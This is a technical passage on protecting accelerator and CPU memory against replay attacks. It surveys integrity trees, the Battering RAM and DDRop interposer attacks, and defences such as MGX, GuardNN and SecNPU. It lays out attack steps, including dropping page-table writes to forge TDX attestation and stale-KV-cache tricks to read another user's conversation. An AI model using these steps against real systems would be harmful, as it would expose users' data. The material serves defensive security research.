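A 16 GB memory contains 2<sup>28</sup> blocks of 64 bytes. Each level of the tree has an eighth as many nodes as the level below, so the tree needs log<sub>8</sub>(2<sup>28</sup>) = 28/3 levels, which rounds up to ten.

| Level | Number of nodes | Total size | Data covered by one node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33,554,432 | 2 GB | 512 bytes |
| 2 | 4,194,304 | 256 MB | 4 KB |
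| 3 | 524,288 | 32 MB | 32 KB |
| 4 | 65,536 | 4 MB | 256 KB |
| 5 | 8,192 | 512 KB | 2 MB |
| 6 | 1,024 | 64 KB | 16 MB |
| 7 | 128 | 8 KB | 128 MB |
| 8 | 16 | 1 KB | 1 GB |
| 9 | 2 | 128 bytes | 8 GB |
| 10 (root) | 1 | 64 bytes | 16 GB |

If only the root is on the chip, reading 64 bytes of data also requires fetching nine nodes. A write has to fetch the nine nodes and then write them all back. The tree takes up about 2.3 GB, or 14% of the memory, because the nodes also contain tags and the tree has several levels. The data's own tags take up additional space unless the designer puts them in the space reserved for ECC.

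The designer can shorten the path by storing a lower level on the chip. Keeping all of level 6 there takes only 64 KB and leaves five nodes to fetch. Keeping level 3 there would leave two but use a quarter of a Blackwell GPU's L2 cache to protect just 16 GB.

Caching helps more. Once the chip has checked a node and cached it on the die, an attacker on the bus can't change it, so the chip can rely on it as it does on the root. A later read has to climb the tree only as far as the first cached node. Writes also take less work, because the chip raises the block's version number in the cached level-1 node and raises the node's own version number only when it evicts the node to DRAM.

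How well this works depends on the access pattern. When an accelerator reads a tensor from beginning to end, one level-1 node serves eight consecutive blocks and one level-2 node serves 64. The tree then adds 1/8 + 1/64 + 1/512 + … = 1/7, or about 14%, to the traffic. An 8-byte tag for every block adds another 12.5%. With both overheads, reading the 16-bit weights of a 27-billion-parameter model on Rubin would take about 3.2 milliseconds instead of 2.5. This rough estimate agrees with *MGX*, which applied general-purpose protection to an open-source accelerator design from Xilinx and measured an overhead of 20% to 30%. The overhead was higher when the memory had less bandwidth.

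Programs that access scattered addresses in a large memory slow down more, because the nodes they need are often not in the cache. Giving each node more children reduces the number of levels. With 64 children per node, 16 GB needs only five levels, but a 64-byte node then has less than a byte for each child. Designers therefore combine one large number for the whole node with a small number for each child. When a small number overflows, the chip has to re-encrypt every block that shares the large one. The alternative that Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues propose ran programs 18.8% faster on average than a 64-child tree, and up to 190% faster.

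### Why large servers have no tree

Intel removed the tree from server SGX because each added level can require another memory access. A tree with eight children per node would need 12 levels to cover the 1.6 TB of Kimi K3, and the version numbers alone would take up 175 GB.

The alternative is to protect only a small part of memory. Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues give the size of SGX's protected area as 96 MB, presumably on early processors that reserved less than the later maximum of 512 MB. A program that needs more has to move pages in and out of the protected area, which can slow it down as much as the longer tree would. Apple's Secure Enclave, the security processor in its devices, also protects a small part of memory against replay.

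For cloud servers, the vendors chose to encrypt everything without guaranteeing freshness. Intel's optional cryptographic integrity mode doesn't guarantee it either, because its tag contains no version number.

Sakurai attributes both Battering RAM and TEE.fail mainly to deterministic encryption. This explains TEE.fail well, but producing a new ciphertext for every write would not by itself prevent replay. If the version numbers are in DRAM without a tree to protect them, the adversary can restore the old number along with the old data. Client SGX resisted replay because its tree also protected the version numbers.

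### Making the bus itself fresh

*SecDDR*, the alternative to trees from Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues, moves part of the work into the memory module. The processor and one of the module's chips share a key, and both count the transfers between them. On a write, the processor XORs the tag with a pad computed from the current count, and the memory chip removes the pad and stores the plain tag. On a read, the chip adds a new pad, which the processor removes before checking the tag. If an attacker records a tag and replays it later, the check fails because the count, and therefore the pad, has changed.

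This protects against recorded replies but not against a write sent to the wrong address, which leaves the old data and tag in place. The processor also sends an encrypted checksum, which the memory chip uses to confirm the address and data before storing anything. If an adversary made the module discard a write, the module's count should fall behind the processor's, and later checks would fail.

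In simulations, *SecDDR* performed within 1% of memory with AES-XTS encryption but no replay protection. It needs no tree, so its overhead does not grow with memory size. But it requires new DRAM chips with cryptographic logic, and customers have to trust those chips. Current servers have neither SecDDR nor a tree.

### Battering RAM

In 2025, researchers from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham published Battering RAM, the attack that used a $50 interposer to break SGX and SEV-SNP by redirecting addresses. Intel and AMD had released software fixes in response to the researchers' earlier attack, BadRAM, and KU Leuven presented Battering RAM as evidence that the hardware was still vulnerable.

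After the startup check for duplicate addresses, the attacker switches on the interposer, which maps a protected address and an attacker-controlled address to the same memory cell.

The attacker can use this to copy ciphertext out through their own address, wait for the victim to overwrite the original, and then put the copy back. Even if the processor decrypts the copy with the wrong tweak and returns noise, writing that noise back through the same address reproduces the original ciphertext. When the victim reads the protected address, the processor uses the right tweak and gets the old plaintext.

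On server SGX, where all enclaves share one key, replay can break confidentiality as well as freshness. An attacker can capture a victim's ciphertext, wait until the operating system gives its address to the attacker's own enclave, and then restore the ciphertext at that address. The attacker's enclave can then read the victim's data in plaintext.

The interposer works only with DDR4. Intel describes the attack as specific to its third-generation Xeon platforms. SecurityWeek reports that the researchers expected a more advanced interposer to work on DDR5 because nobody had fixed the underlying problem.

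Intel said that cryptographic integrity can provide additional protection against duplicate addresses. This is plausible for ciphertext from a different address or key, because the tag covers both, but the check would not detect old ciphertext returned to its original address with its original tag. Intel lists the feature for fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, so it does not help owners of third-generation machines.

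### DDRop

DDRop, published in September 2026, showed that the researchers were right about DDR5. Four of its nine authors also worked on Battering RAM. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), DDRop is the first active interposer attack on DDR5 and the first to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system.

DDR5 sends commands in a new format that makes it impractical to redirect addresses as Battering RAM did. De Meulemeester and colleagues instead exploit the bus's error handling. A memory module checks the parity of each command, discards any command that arrives damaged, and then alerts the processor over a separate wire. The interposer deliberately damages a write command and blocks the alert. The module discards the write and the processor does not resend it, so the old data stays in memory with its old tag.

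The interposer's parts cost $159 per device in a batch of ten, not counting development and assembly. Unlike the equipment for TEE.fail, the interposer runs at the normal speed of the bus, so the attacker does not have to slow the memory down. Installing it takes minutes. After that, the attacker works entirely through software, but must control the hypervisor, the operating system and the machine's startup firmware.

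On TDX, the researchers attacked the page tables, which translate a virtual machine's addresses into physical ones. For a protected virtual machine, Intel's firmware manages these tables and the processor encrypts them with that machine's key. The attack has three steps.

1. The attacker starts their own protected virtual machine and prepares a page of memory whose ciphertext decrypts to page-table entries of their choice.
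2. The hypervisor asks the firmware to turn this page into a new page table. The firmware tries to clear it by writing empty entries, and the interposer drops those writes.
3. The processor reads the old contents as a page table. The attacker's virtual machine can now reach any physical address in memory.

This works every time and requires no bug in the firmware or the victim's virtual machine. The attacker's options after that depend on the integrity mode.

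| Result on TDX | Logical integrity (default) | Cryptographic integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt another customer's virtual machine | Yes | No |
| Switch a victim to debug mode and read its memory | Yes | No |
| Make the attacker's own virtual machine pass as a trusted one | Yes | Yes |

For the last result, the attacker overwrites the launch measurement, which records what their own virtual machine contained when it started. The genuine machine then produces the report itself, so the attacker doesn't need a stolen key like the one TEE.fail used to forge reports.

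Customers who rent GPUs are at risk too, because they also rely on the CPU's report.

DDRop affects AMD less than Intel. It can make a virtual machine under SEV-SNP continue with old data, but De Meulemeester and colleagues claim forged attestation only for TDX. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* also describes the impact on SEV-SNP as more limited. Server SGX is vulnerable too. DDRop does not target ordinary laptops and phones, since they are not meant to protect data from their owners.

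### Vendors' replies and checks at startup

Intel and AMD acknowledged DDRop but said it was outside their threat models because it needs physical access. They had taken the same position on Battering RAM, when Intel stated that its memory encryption does not protect against replay by a physical attacker. SC Media reports that no simple software patch can fix DDRop.

De Meulemeester and colleagues reply that confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider. They say an attacker could reach the machine through technicians, contractors or law enforcement, or by tampering with it during shipping. The vendors are right that they never promised freshness, but DDRop weakens the argument that physical security in the data centre can substitute for it, because an attacker who needs a few minutes with the server once is much harder to keep out than one who has to stay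 beside it with a signal analyser.

The firmware could make the attack harder by deliberately sending a command with wrong parity at startup and checking whether the module's alert arrives. This would expose an interposer that always blocks the alert. But an attacker could leave the alert wire connected until the test is over, just as Battering RAM waits until the check for duplicate addresses has finished. Repeating the test at unpredictable times while the machine is running would be better, although an interposer that blocks only the alerts it has caused could still pass.

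Proving a machine's location does not fully solve the problem either. Sakurai's *TEE Anchor* excludes supply-chain tampering from its threat model. If someone installs an interposer during shipping, the data centre would unknowingly vouch for the compromised machine by signing its identifier.

### What stale data could do in an accelerator

Battering RAM and DDRop both attacked server processors. The cases below are inferences from how accelerators use memory, not experimental results. They assume that the adversary can replay data or drop writes on the accelerator's memory bus and that the chip has no freshness check.

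During inference, the accelerator writes the weights once, so an adversary normally has no older version to replay unless the model is updated. Suppose a company finds that its model gives dangerous medical advice and loads a corrected version at the same addresses under the same key. If an adversary drops the writes, the old model stays in service while the software reports that the update succeeded. The adversary could also drop the writes for only some layers. Fine-tuning often changes the weights only slightly, so a mixture of the two versions might work well enough that nobody notices.

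Training offers many more opportunities, because the accelerator updates the weights at every step. If an update should reduce a weight from 0.500 to 0.499, dropping the write leaves it at 0.500. An adversary who drops every update to one layer freezes it. The other layers would continue to learn and partly compensate, so the developers might see only a slightly worse model.

Because the accelerator reuses its buffers, an adversary who drops the writes of one layer's output makes the next layer read the previous patient's feature map. The remaining layers compute correctly on this stale data, and the network reports the previous patient's result. For the layer in the earlier worked example, whose output is 401,408 bytes, the adversary would have to drop 6,272 writes of 64 bytes each. In a network such as ResNet, where some connections skip layers, they would have to replace every feature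 map that later layers still need.

An adversary who is also a user of the service could choose another patient's result. They submit a scan of a healthy person, let the accelerator store the feature map, and drop the writes when the next patient's scan arrives. The network then reads the old feature map and reports that the patient is healthy. Unlike the search for damaging bit flips, this attack requires no knowledge of the weights.

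An adversary could also reverse the order to steal data. If they submit a scan after the victim and drop the writes during their own request, the accelerator finishes processing the victim's feature map and sends the result to the adversary. Encryption does not prevent this because the chip decrypts the data.

**A stale KV cache.** A language model reads the KV cache to take earlier tokens into account. When one user's request ends, the server can give the same memory to another user. If the adversary drops the writes that should replace the old entries, the model continues from the previous user's conversation. An adversary who is the new user could ask for a summary of the text so far and might receive a summary of the previous user's prompt. The old entries would have to be in the right positions and in nearly every layer, otherwise the model would mix the two conversations and probably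 produce nonsense. A hostile host that controls where the server places each request could arrange this more easily.

Clearing the memory between users does not help, because clearing is also a write that the adversary can drop. Using a new key for each user's feature maps and KV cache is more effective, because another user's old data then decrypts to noise, and an authentication check would detect it. A new key for each model also prevents an adversary from keeping the old model's weights in use.

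Within a single request, however, the accelerator writes to the same buffers many times, so an adversary could still return an earlier layer's output or an earlier state of the same conversation. Changing the key for every write would amount to keeping a version number. To detect old data, the chip needs to know which version to expect, from a source that the adversary cannot roll back.

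## Version numbers an accelerator can work out for itself

An accelerator runs a neural network on a schedule that software fixes in advance, so it can calculate how many times it has written to any address. It therefore doesn't need to store version numbers in DRAM, where an adversary could replay them. This is the central idea of *MGX*, which Muhammad Umar designed with Hua, Zhang and Suh, who are known for the 2018 attack on network architectures.

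### Two requirements

On a CPU, the program, its input and the state of the caches determine when data returns to DRAM. On an accelerator, a compiler decides beforehand which layer writes to which addresses and how many times. A small control processor on the chip carries out this plan and, in *MGX*, also gives the encryption engine a version number with every read and write.

The 2020 preprint of *MGX* sets two requirements for these numbers:

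- **Security:** each write to an address uses a number that the chip has never used there before under the same key.
- **Correctness:** each read uses the number from the latest write to that address.

The first requirement keeps counter-mode pads from repeating. The second ensures that the chip always checks a tag against the latest write, so old data fails the check. An integrity tree proves that version numbers fetched from DRAM are current, so numbers that never leave the chip don't need one. The tags stay in DRAM. The version numbers can be public, because an adversary who can't change them gains nothing from knowing them.

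A whole tensor can share one version number, and the chip can write its parts in any order as long as it writes each address once. Reads can follow any pattern because they do not change version numbers, so a language model can look up scattered rows of its embedding table or fetch only some of its experts.

### A three-layer example

Suppose a hospital's accelerator has loaded its first model and is processing its seventh scan, so its model counter is at 1 and its input counter is at 7. The model counter is the version number for all the weights. The version number for a feature map is the input counter joined to the layer number, written here with a dot between them. The network has three layers, and the accelerator alternates between two buffers, A and B.

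| Step | Number for reading weights | Number for reading features | Number for writing output | Output buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load the scan | – | – | 7.0 | A |
| Layer 1 | 1 | 7.0 | 7.1 | B |
| Layer 2 | 1 | 7.1 | 7.2 | A |
| Layer 3 | 1 | 7.2 | 7.3 | B |

For the next scan, the input counter rises to 8. The writes to buffer A are now numbered 8.0 and 8.2, where the previous scan used 7.0 and 7.2, so no version number repeats in that buffer. If an adversary answers layer 2's read with the previous patient's feature map, the check fails because the map's tag was computed with 7.1 and the chip verifies it with 8.1. Returning data from an earlier stage of the same scan also fails, because that data's tag was computed with 8.0 and the chip verifies layer 3's read with 8.2.

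Some layers write to the same address more than once. If a layer's input does not fit on the chip, the accelerator adds up each output tile in several rounds and stores the partial sums in DRAM. With two rounds, it writes the tile with number *n* + 1, reads it back with *n* + 1, and writes the final values with *n* + 2. If layer *k* writes its output *t*<sub>*k*</sub> times, the final output of layer *i* has the number

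*n* + *t*<sub>1</sub> + *t*<sub>2</sub> + … + *t*<sub>*i*</sub>

The compiler has all these values. When a connection skips layers, as in ResNet, the chip uses the number of the layer that produced the data.

Different kinds of data must not share version numbers either. With eight bits for the layer number, a feature map numbered 7.2 has the version number 7 × 256 + 2 = 1,794. During training, the weights' version number will eventually reach 1,794 too. If software had by then moved the weights to an address that once held that feature map, the chip would reuse an encryption pad. The 2022 version of *MGX* avoids this by reserving two bits of the version number to mark the data as features, weights or gradients.

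The chip needs very little memory to keep track of version numbers. A simple implementation stores one 64-bit number for each layer's features and one for all the weights, which takes 1 KB for a 127-layer network. *MGX* estimates that a 1,000-layer network processing 1,000 inputs per second could run for 280,000 years before the version numbers ran out.

### What training adds

Training first runs the network forwards, then works backwards from the last layer to compute gradients, which indicate how to change each weight. The accelerator has to keep every feature map from the forward pass, but reading them again does not change their version numbers. Gradients pass from layer to layer much as feature maps do, and the accelerator assigns their version numbers in a similar way.

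Training differs mainly in that the weights' version number rises at every step. If the number is 499, the chip reads each layer's weights with 499, writes the updated weights with 500, and uses 500 for all reads in the next step. If an adversary drops a layer's update to freeze its weights, the old weights still have a tag for 499 and fail the next check, which expects 500. Many training methods also store running averages for every weight. The chip normally updates these once per step too, so they could share the weights' number.

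### How much MGX saves

The 2020 preprint and the 2022 version report quite different savings, largely because they simulated different hardware and networks.

| | 2020 preprint | 2022 version |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated accelerator | An open-source design from Xilinx | One based on Google's first TPU and one similar to a Samsung phone NPU |
| Networks | Four image-recognition networks | Image recognition, the language model BERT and a recommendation model |
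| Data covered by one tag | 1 KB | 512 bytes in most cases |
| Slowdown with an integrity tree | 15% for inference, 24% for training | 24% on the large accelerator, 32% on the small one |
| Slowdown with *MGX* | Under 1% | 3.2% for inference, 4.7% for training |

The preprint summarizes the overhead of general-purpose protection as 20% to 30%, although its average for inference is lower. The 2022 figures are a better guide because they include networks that depend more heavily on memory. For the recommendation model, general-purpose protection increased memory traffic by 55%.

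The 2022 version of *MGX* also tests on-chip version numbers on their own, with a tag for every 64 bytes as in a CPU. This reduces the slowdown to 8% for inference and 12% for training. Larger authentication blocks account for the rest of the improvement. Neither version of the paper simulates the step that updates the weights, so the training figures are approximate. BERT reads text but does not generate it one token at a time, so the results do not cover a KV cache.

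The savings make security depend on software in a new way. An integrity tree works whatever program the chip runs, but in *MGX* a compiler bug that reused a version number could expose data. Users can check through attestation which program the accelerator is running, but not whether that program generates version numbers correctly. The 2022 version of the paper also relies on the host CPU having a TEE, whereas the preprint treats the host as untrusted. TEE.fail and DDRop broke the TEEs of current server CPUs through their memory buses, so a well-protected accelerator could still depend on a host that is easier to attack.

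### GuardNN and the untrusted host

*GuardNN*, from the same four researchers, requires the user to trust only the accelerator. An ordinary host can run the complicated machine-learning software and decide what the accelerator does next, but it can give the accelerator only a small set of instructions.

| Instruction | What the accelerator does |
|---|---|
| InitSession | Agrees on a key with the user, creates a new memory key and sets all counters to zero |
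| SetWeight, SetInput | Imports encrypted weights or an input and raises the matching counter |
| Forward | Runs part of the network and raises the counter for feature writes |
| SetReadCTR | Takes the number for reading features from the host |
| ExportOutput | Encrypts the result with the user's key |
| SignOutput | Signs hashes of the weights, input, output and instructions |

The accelerator generates the version numbers for writes, so a hostile host cannot make it reuse a pad. The host supplies the version numbers for reads, so the accelerator does not have to track the network's structure. If the host supplies a wrong one, the data only decrypts to noise.

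This allows *GuardNN* to offer confidentiality without any integrity checks. On a CPU, a program corrupted by tampering might send out secrets unencrypted. *GuardNN* has no instruction that outputs plaintext, and the timing and memory accesses of its instructions don't depend on the data. An adversary who corrupts a scan can therefore change the diagnosis but not read it. Omitting integrity checks avoids the overhead of tags, but a hospital would get no warning that the diagnosis was wrong.

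The guarantee assumes that one user owns both the model and the input. If a company served a secret model to outside customers, a dishonest customer could work with the host to extract it. The host could run a single layer on inputs that are all zero except for one value, and the customer could read the weights from the results.

With integrity protection on, *GuardNN* relies partly on the user to detect replay. A host working with an attacker on the bus could supply an old version number for a read along with old data, and the tag would match. But the accelerator includes every instruction and its arguments in a signed hash, and the user can detect the wrong number by comparing this hash with the one for the correct sequence of instructions. This protection depends on the user knowing that sequence and making the comparison before using the result.

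The researchers built the confidentiality-only version on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits designers can reconfigure. It slowed four image-recognition networks by at most 3.1%, mainly because its three AES engines could not always keep up with the memory. A fourth engine would cut the maximum to 1.9%. Signing a result on this prototype takes 4.8 milliseconds, longer than the 4 milliseconds the fastest 8-bit configuration takes to process an AlexNet image. Signing every result would more than halve the speed for AlexNet unless the prototype signed each result while processing the next image.

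In simulations of a larger accelerator, full protection slowed inference by about 5% and training by about 7%. The text of *GuardNN* gives these figures as 1.05% and 1.07%, but its comparison table lists an overhead of 1.05×, so the percentages are probably misprints.

### A small table in protected memory

In phones and cars, the NPU is often on the same chip as the CPU and shares its DRAM. For such chips, *TNPU* (Lee, Kim and colleagues) stores one version number per tensor in a table. The table sits in a 128 MB region of DRAM that a conventional integrity tree protects. Software in a CPU enclave looks up the number whenever the NPU loads or stores data. While a layer writes its output in tiles, the software gives each tile its own entry, then merges the entries once they all have the same number. For the 14 networks tested, the table averaged 1.3 KB and took up at most 7.5 KB.

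A table of version numbers can handle schedules that are hard to express as a formula, because the software can record each write. But the CPU then needs some memory protected by an integrity tree, and Intel's server processors no longer have such memory.

*TNPU*, by Lee, Kim and colleagues, uses version numbers only in the tags and encrypts the data with AES-XTS. It therefore detects old data but still reveals when a value repeats at the same address. It slowed the smaller of two simulated NPUs by 9.0%, compared with 21.1% when a tree protected all the memory. Most of the remaining slowdown comes from the tags, since every 64 bytes of data has an 8-byte tag.

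Shrivastava and Sarangi (2022), in *Seculator*, design another secure NPU around predictable memory accesses.

### GPUs and common version numbers

A GPU's writes to memory are harder to predict because it runs many kinds of programs and its caches determine when modified data goes back to DRAM. *Common Counters*, by Na, Lee and colleagues, therefore keeps a version number for every line of memory and protects these numbers with a tree, but the GPU can usually avoid looking them up.

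One study found that GPU programs often write evenly across large areas of memory. In seven real applications, including two image-recognition networks, an average of 59.6% of the 32 KB pieces of memory had every line written the same number of times. Together, these pieces had at most five different version numbers in each application.

The proposed GPU stores up to 15 common version numbers for each program. A separate table has a 4-bit entry for each 128 KB segment of memory, which either points to one of these numbers or indicates that none applies. When the GPU reads from a segment with a common number, it can skip fetching the individual version number and checking the tree. As soon as it writes to the segment, it marks the entry as invalid. After each kernel, it scans the segments that changed and restores the entry for any segment whose version numbers all match again.

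In simulations, this reduced the slowdown to 2.9%, compared with 11.5% for the best earlier design. Both figures assume that the tags are stored in the memory's ECC chips and take no extra time to transfer. The individual version numbers still take up space in DRAM, but security does not depend on the compiler counting correctly. Irregular programs run more slowly but are just as secure.

### The KV cache

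Version numbers are harder to work out for a language model's KV cache, because the server decides during operation which request gets which memory. It usually divides the cache into pages, assigns them to a request as the text grows, and reassigns them to other requests afterwards. The accelerator writes each token's entry once and reads it at every later step of the same request. The solution below is an inference from *MGX*'s two requirements and has not been tested.

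Using the token's position in the text as the version number would be unsafe, because the fifth token of every conversation would have the number 5. If two conversations used the same page, the pads would repeat and an old entry would pass the check.

A counter that increases each time the model runs would avoid repeating version numbers. However, the chip would have to store the count at which it wrote each token, since the server may pause a request and resume it later. At 8 bytes per token, a conversation of 100,000 tokens would need 800 KB of on-chip memory.

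A request counter satisfies both requirements with much less storage, because the chip has to store only one number per active request. The chip increments the counter whenever a new request starts and uses the new value as the version number for all of that request's entries. If requests 41 and 42 use the same place in the cache, one after the other, the first request's entries there have version number 41 and the second's have 42.

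| Event | Number the chip uses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Request 41 writes an entry | 41 | The tag belongs to 41 |
| Request 41 reads it for the next token | 41 | The check passes |
| Request 42 receives the page and writes its own entry | 42 | New pad and new tag |
| An adversary restores the old entry, and request 42 reads it | 42 | The check fails |

The version number therefore has to include the request counter. It does not need to include the layer or the token's position, because they already determine the address. This version number defeats the attack in which a new user asks for a summary of the previous user's conversation, even if both users' data is protected with the same key.

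This works only if the accelerator writes each entry once per request, and some common optimisations break that rule. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them together. If the large model rejects any, the accelerator overwrites their entries with different data under the same request number, so the pads repeat. The accelerator could avoid this by keeping unconfirmed entries on-chip. Suppose a token's entry takes 4 KB in each of 64 layers, or 256 KB in total. Five unconfirmed tokens would then need about 1.3 MB per user, which is practical for a few users but not for hundreds.

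Tags can also break the rule. If one tag covers the entries of two tokens, the chip has to replace it when the second token arrives. The old tag would still be valid for the old contents, so an adversary could undo the second write. The chip should either use a separate tag for each token's entry or use a version number that includes how many tokens have been written.

Servers also save work by letting requests share the entries for identical text, such as a chatbot's standing instructions. Request 42 then has to read entries that request 41 wrote. One solution is to store a version number for each page instead of each request. In the example above, a page for 16 tokens would take up 4 MB, so a 100 GB cache would have about 24,000 pages. At 8 bytes each, the version numbers would need 190 KB of on-chip memory, whereas storing a 56-bit number for every 64 bytes of the cache would need 11 GB.

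Sharing weakens the separation between users. If each request had its own version number, the check would fail when a hostile host directed request 42 to request 41's private page. The check would pass with one number per page, so trusted software has to decide which requests may read which pages.

### Skipped writes

When an accelerator skips zeros or unimportant parts of a feature map, the number of writes depends on the input. *MGX* still works because a skipped write leaves a version number unused. If a layer writes tiles 1 and 3 with version number 7.2 and skips tile 2, the next layer reads tiles 1 and 3 with 7.2 and skips tile 2.

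The next layer needs a record of which tiles to skip. If it read tile 2, the data would have an older version number, and the chip would falsely report an attack. Compressed formats already store the positions of the remaining values, and the chip can protect these positions with the same version number. The researchers ran several pruning methods in a software emulation, and the scheme worked with all of them. In one test on ResNet-50, feature-map accesses varied between 1.9 and 2.2 million per image.

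Training a mixture-of-experts model could cause more trouble, because *MGX* assumes that the accelerator updates all the weights equally often. If the accelerator updated only the experts that received tokens in the latest step, those experts would no longer share a version number with the other weights. The accelerator could rewrite every expert at each step or store one version number per expert. For a layer with 896 experts, as in Kimi K3, 8-byte numbers would take about 7 KB.

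### Several tenants and lost counters

If several customers share an accelerator, separate counters are safe only with separate keys. Suppose customers A and B share a key and each has an input counter that starts at zero. If A's memory later passes to B, both may write to the same address with version number 5.2 and so use the same pad. The chip can prevent this with one counter for all customers or a separate key for each. Na and colleagues' GPU design gives each program a new key when it resets that program's version numbers. The instruction that starts a *GuardNN* session clears the previous session's keys and counters, so serving two customers at once would require a second set of both.

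Version numbers do not protect customers' data from one another inside the chip, where it is in plaintext. *sNPU*, by Feng, Feng and colleagues, describes how one task could read another's data from an NPU's on-chip memory, and cites LeftoverLocals, a vulnerability of this kind that affected Apple, AMD and Qualcomm hardware. The sNPU design isolates tasks within the NPU but does not cover bus snooping, so a shared accelerator would need both kinds of protection.

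If a reset returns the counters to zero but keeps the same key, it causes the same problem as a second customer. Saving the counters to a disk or DRAM would not help, because an adversary could restore an old copy. *GuardNN* solves this by creating a new random key whenever it sets the counters to zero. Everything encrypted under the old key becomes unreadable, but an accelerator rarely holds the only copy of anything important. Rubin's PCIe link carries about 128 GB/s in each direction, so reloading the 16-bit weights of a 27-billion-parameter model would take about 0.4 seconds. The server would also have to recompute the KV caches, and a training run would lose its progress since the last saved copy. The hardware must ensure that no fault or power-saving mode can clear the counters without replacing the key.

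### A design for language models

In *SecNPU*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) adapt memory protection to language models on an NPU with its own memory. They argue that the CPU should not manage the version numbers and tags, because the NPU then has to communicate with the CPU the whole time it is generating an answer. In their tests on models with 1.1 to 9 billion weights, this communication took about 40% of the time spent generating tokens after the first. A table of version numbers in CPU memory may therefore suit a small NPU on the same chip as the CPU much better than a separate accelerator running a language model.

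Starting the model was slow for a different reason. Tags depend on addresses, and the software rearranges the weights when it copies them from the CPU's memory to the NPU's, so the system has to compute all the tags again. Preparing the protected data this way took 60% to 75% of the time before the first token.

*SecNPU* keeps a table that translates the NPU's addresses back to the original ones, so the original tags remain valid. The table is small because the software moves weights in large blocks, for example of 1 MB. The NPU starts processing the prompt while the tags are still arriving, and checks them later. To be safe, it would have to finish these checks before releasing the first token.

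In simulations by Peng and colleagues, *SecNPU* generated tokens 1.51 times as fast as a design that leaves all protection to the CPU, and 1.22 times as fast as one that divides the work between the CPU and the NPU. The added circuits increased the NPU's area by 1.63% and its power consumption by 6.6%. Unlike *MGX*, *SecNPU* includes on-chip caches for version numbers and tags.

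## The cost of tags and encryption at accelerator bandwidth

Even when the chip computes version numbers itself, it still has to fetch authentication tags from DRAM and encrypt or decrypt data as fast as the memory can move it. Larger authentication blocks need fewer tags, but they can make the chip read data it does not need. Encryption at full speed takes one or two AES engines on a small chip and hundreds on a data-centre GPU.

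### The size of an authentication block

An 8-byte tag for every 64 bytes of data adds 12.5% to memory traffic, while one for every 512 bytes adds 1.6%. For the 1.6 TB of Kimi K3, using 512-byte blocks instead of 64-byte blocks would reduce the tags from 200 GB to 25 GB.

The chip can check a tag only if it has all the data that the tag covers. If it needs 64 bytes from a 512-byte block covered by one tag, it has to fetch all 512. If it changes only part of a block, it has to read the rest before it can compute the new tag.

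This hardly matters for the weights of a dense language model, because the accelerator reads whole matrices in a fixed order. Feature maps in image networks are more difficult, because a layer often reads its input in tiles of a different shape from those the previous layer wrote.

### When tiles do not line up

Suppose a feature map has 12 × 12 positions, with 64 one-byte values at each. One layer writes it in tiles of 4 × 4 positions, and the next reads it in tiles of 6 × 6. If each output tile is one authentication block, the first input tile covers one block completely and parts of three others. The chip has to fetch all four blocks, a total of 64 positions, to use 36 of them.

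The table compares four block sizes. The totals are for all four input tiles, which contain 9,216 bytes of useful data.

| Block, in positions | Blocks per input tile | Unneeded data | Tags | Extra traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 36 | 0 | 1,152 bytes | 12.5% |
| 2 × 2 | 9 | 0 | 288 bytes | 3.1% |
| 2 × 4 | 6 | 3,072 bytes | 192 bytes | 35.4% |
| 4 × 4 | 4 | 7,168 bytes | 128 bytes | 79.2% |

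Blocks of 2 × 2 work best because 2 is the largest number that divides both 4 and 6, so no block crosses the edge of a tile. In *S2Loop*, Strzeszynski, Tong and colleagues use the same grid with a single value at each position and a tag the size of one value. They count 36 extra reads for 2 × 2 blocks and 72 for 2 × 4. A larger tag can reverse this result. With one-byte values and 8-byte tags, the 2 × 2 blocks would add 288 bytes and the 2 × 4 blocks only 240.

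Convolution causes another kind of mismatch. A layer with a 3 × 3 filter and a stride of 1 needs 6 × 6 inputs to compute 4 × 4 outputs, so neighbouring input tiles overlap by two rows or columns. If every input tile were a separate block, the chip would have to store the overlapping data twice, encrypted differently each time.

The chip can also recompute the tags between two layers. It reads the finished feature map, checks the old tags and creates new ones that suit the next layer. This lets each layer use its ideal blocks, but it takes an extra pass over the data.

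### Searching for better blocks

In *SecureLoop*, Lee, Yan and colleagues treat the choice of blocks as part of scheduling, which determines how an accelerator divides a layer into tiles and the order in which it computes them. Their tool works in three steps.

1. It looks for good schedules for each layer with an existing program, Timeloop. It replaces the memory's bandwidth with that of the AES engines if they are slower.
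2. It tries every block length for each tensor, with blocks running along either the rows or the columns, and counts the extra traffic.
3. It keeps the six best schedules for each layer and looks for a combination that works well for the whole network. It repeatedly changes one layer's schedule at random, accepting improvements and, early in the search, some changes for the worse. This method is known as simulated annealing.

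The second step would be slow if the tool had to simulate every memory access. Instead, it uses the fact that in a tile *w* values wide, block number *k* of length *u* starts in column

(*u* × *k*) mod *w*

where mod gives the remainder after division. The tool can then calculate how many blocks overlap the next layer's tile without listing them.

In one example, a layer writes a tile of 30 × 30 values, and the next layer's tile covers only the last 20 columns. If the blocks run along the rows, the best length is 10 values, which takes 60 tags. If they run down the columns, a block of 300 values fills ten columns, so only two tags are needed. Neither choice fetches unneeded data.

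Lee and colleagues simulated a small accelerator with 168 arithmetic units and 131 kB of on-chip buffer, based on the low-power research chip Eyeriss. The table gives the running time as a multiple of the unprotected running time.

| Network | One block per tile | Best blocks | Best blocks and combined schedules |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, convolutional layers | 1.44 | 1.40 | 1.39 |
| ResNet18 | 2.37 | 2.28 | 2.25 |
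| MobileNetV2 | 14.77 | 10.35 | 9.86 |

*SecureLoop* reduced running time by 33% for MobileNetV2 but by only 3% to 5% for the other two networks. Even with the best schedule, MobileNetV2 took almost ten times as long as it would without protection, mainly because encryption is slow. The simulated memory delivers 64 bytes per cycle, while each of the chip's three AES engines takes 11 cycles to process 16 bytes.

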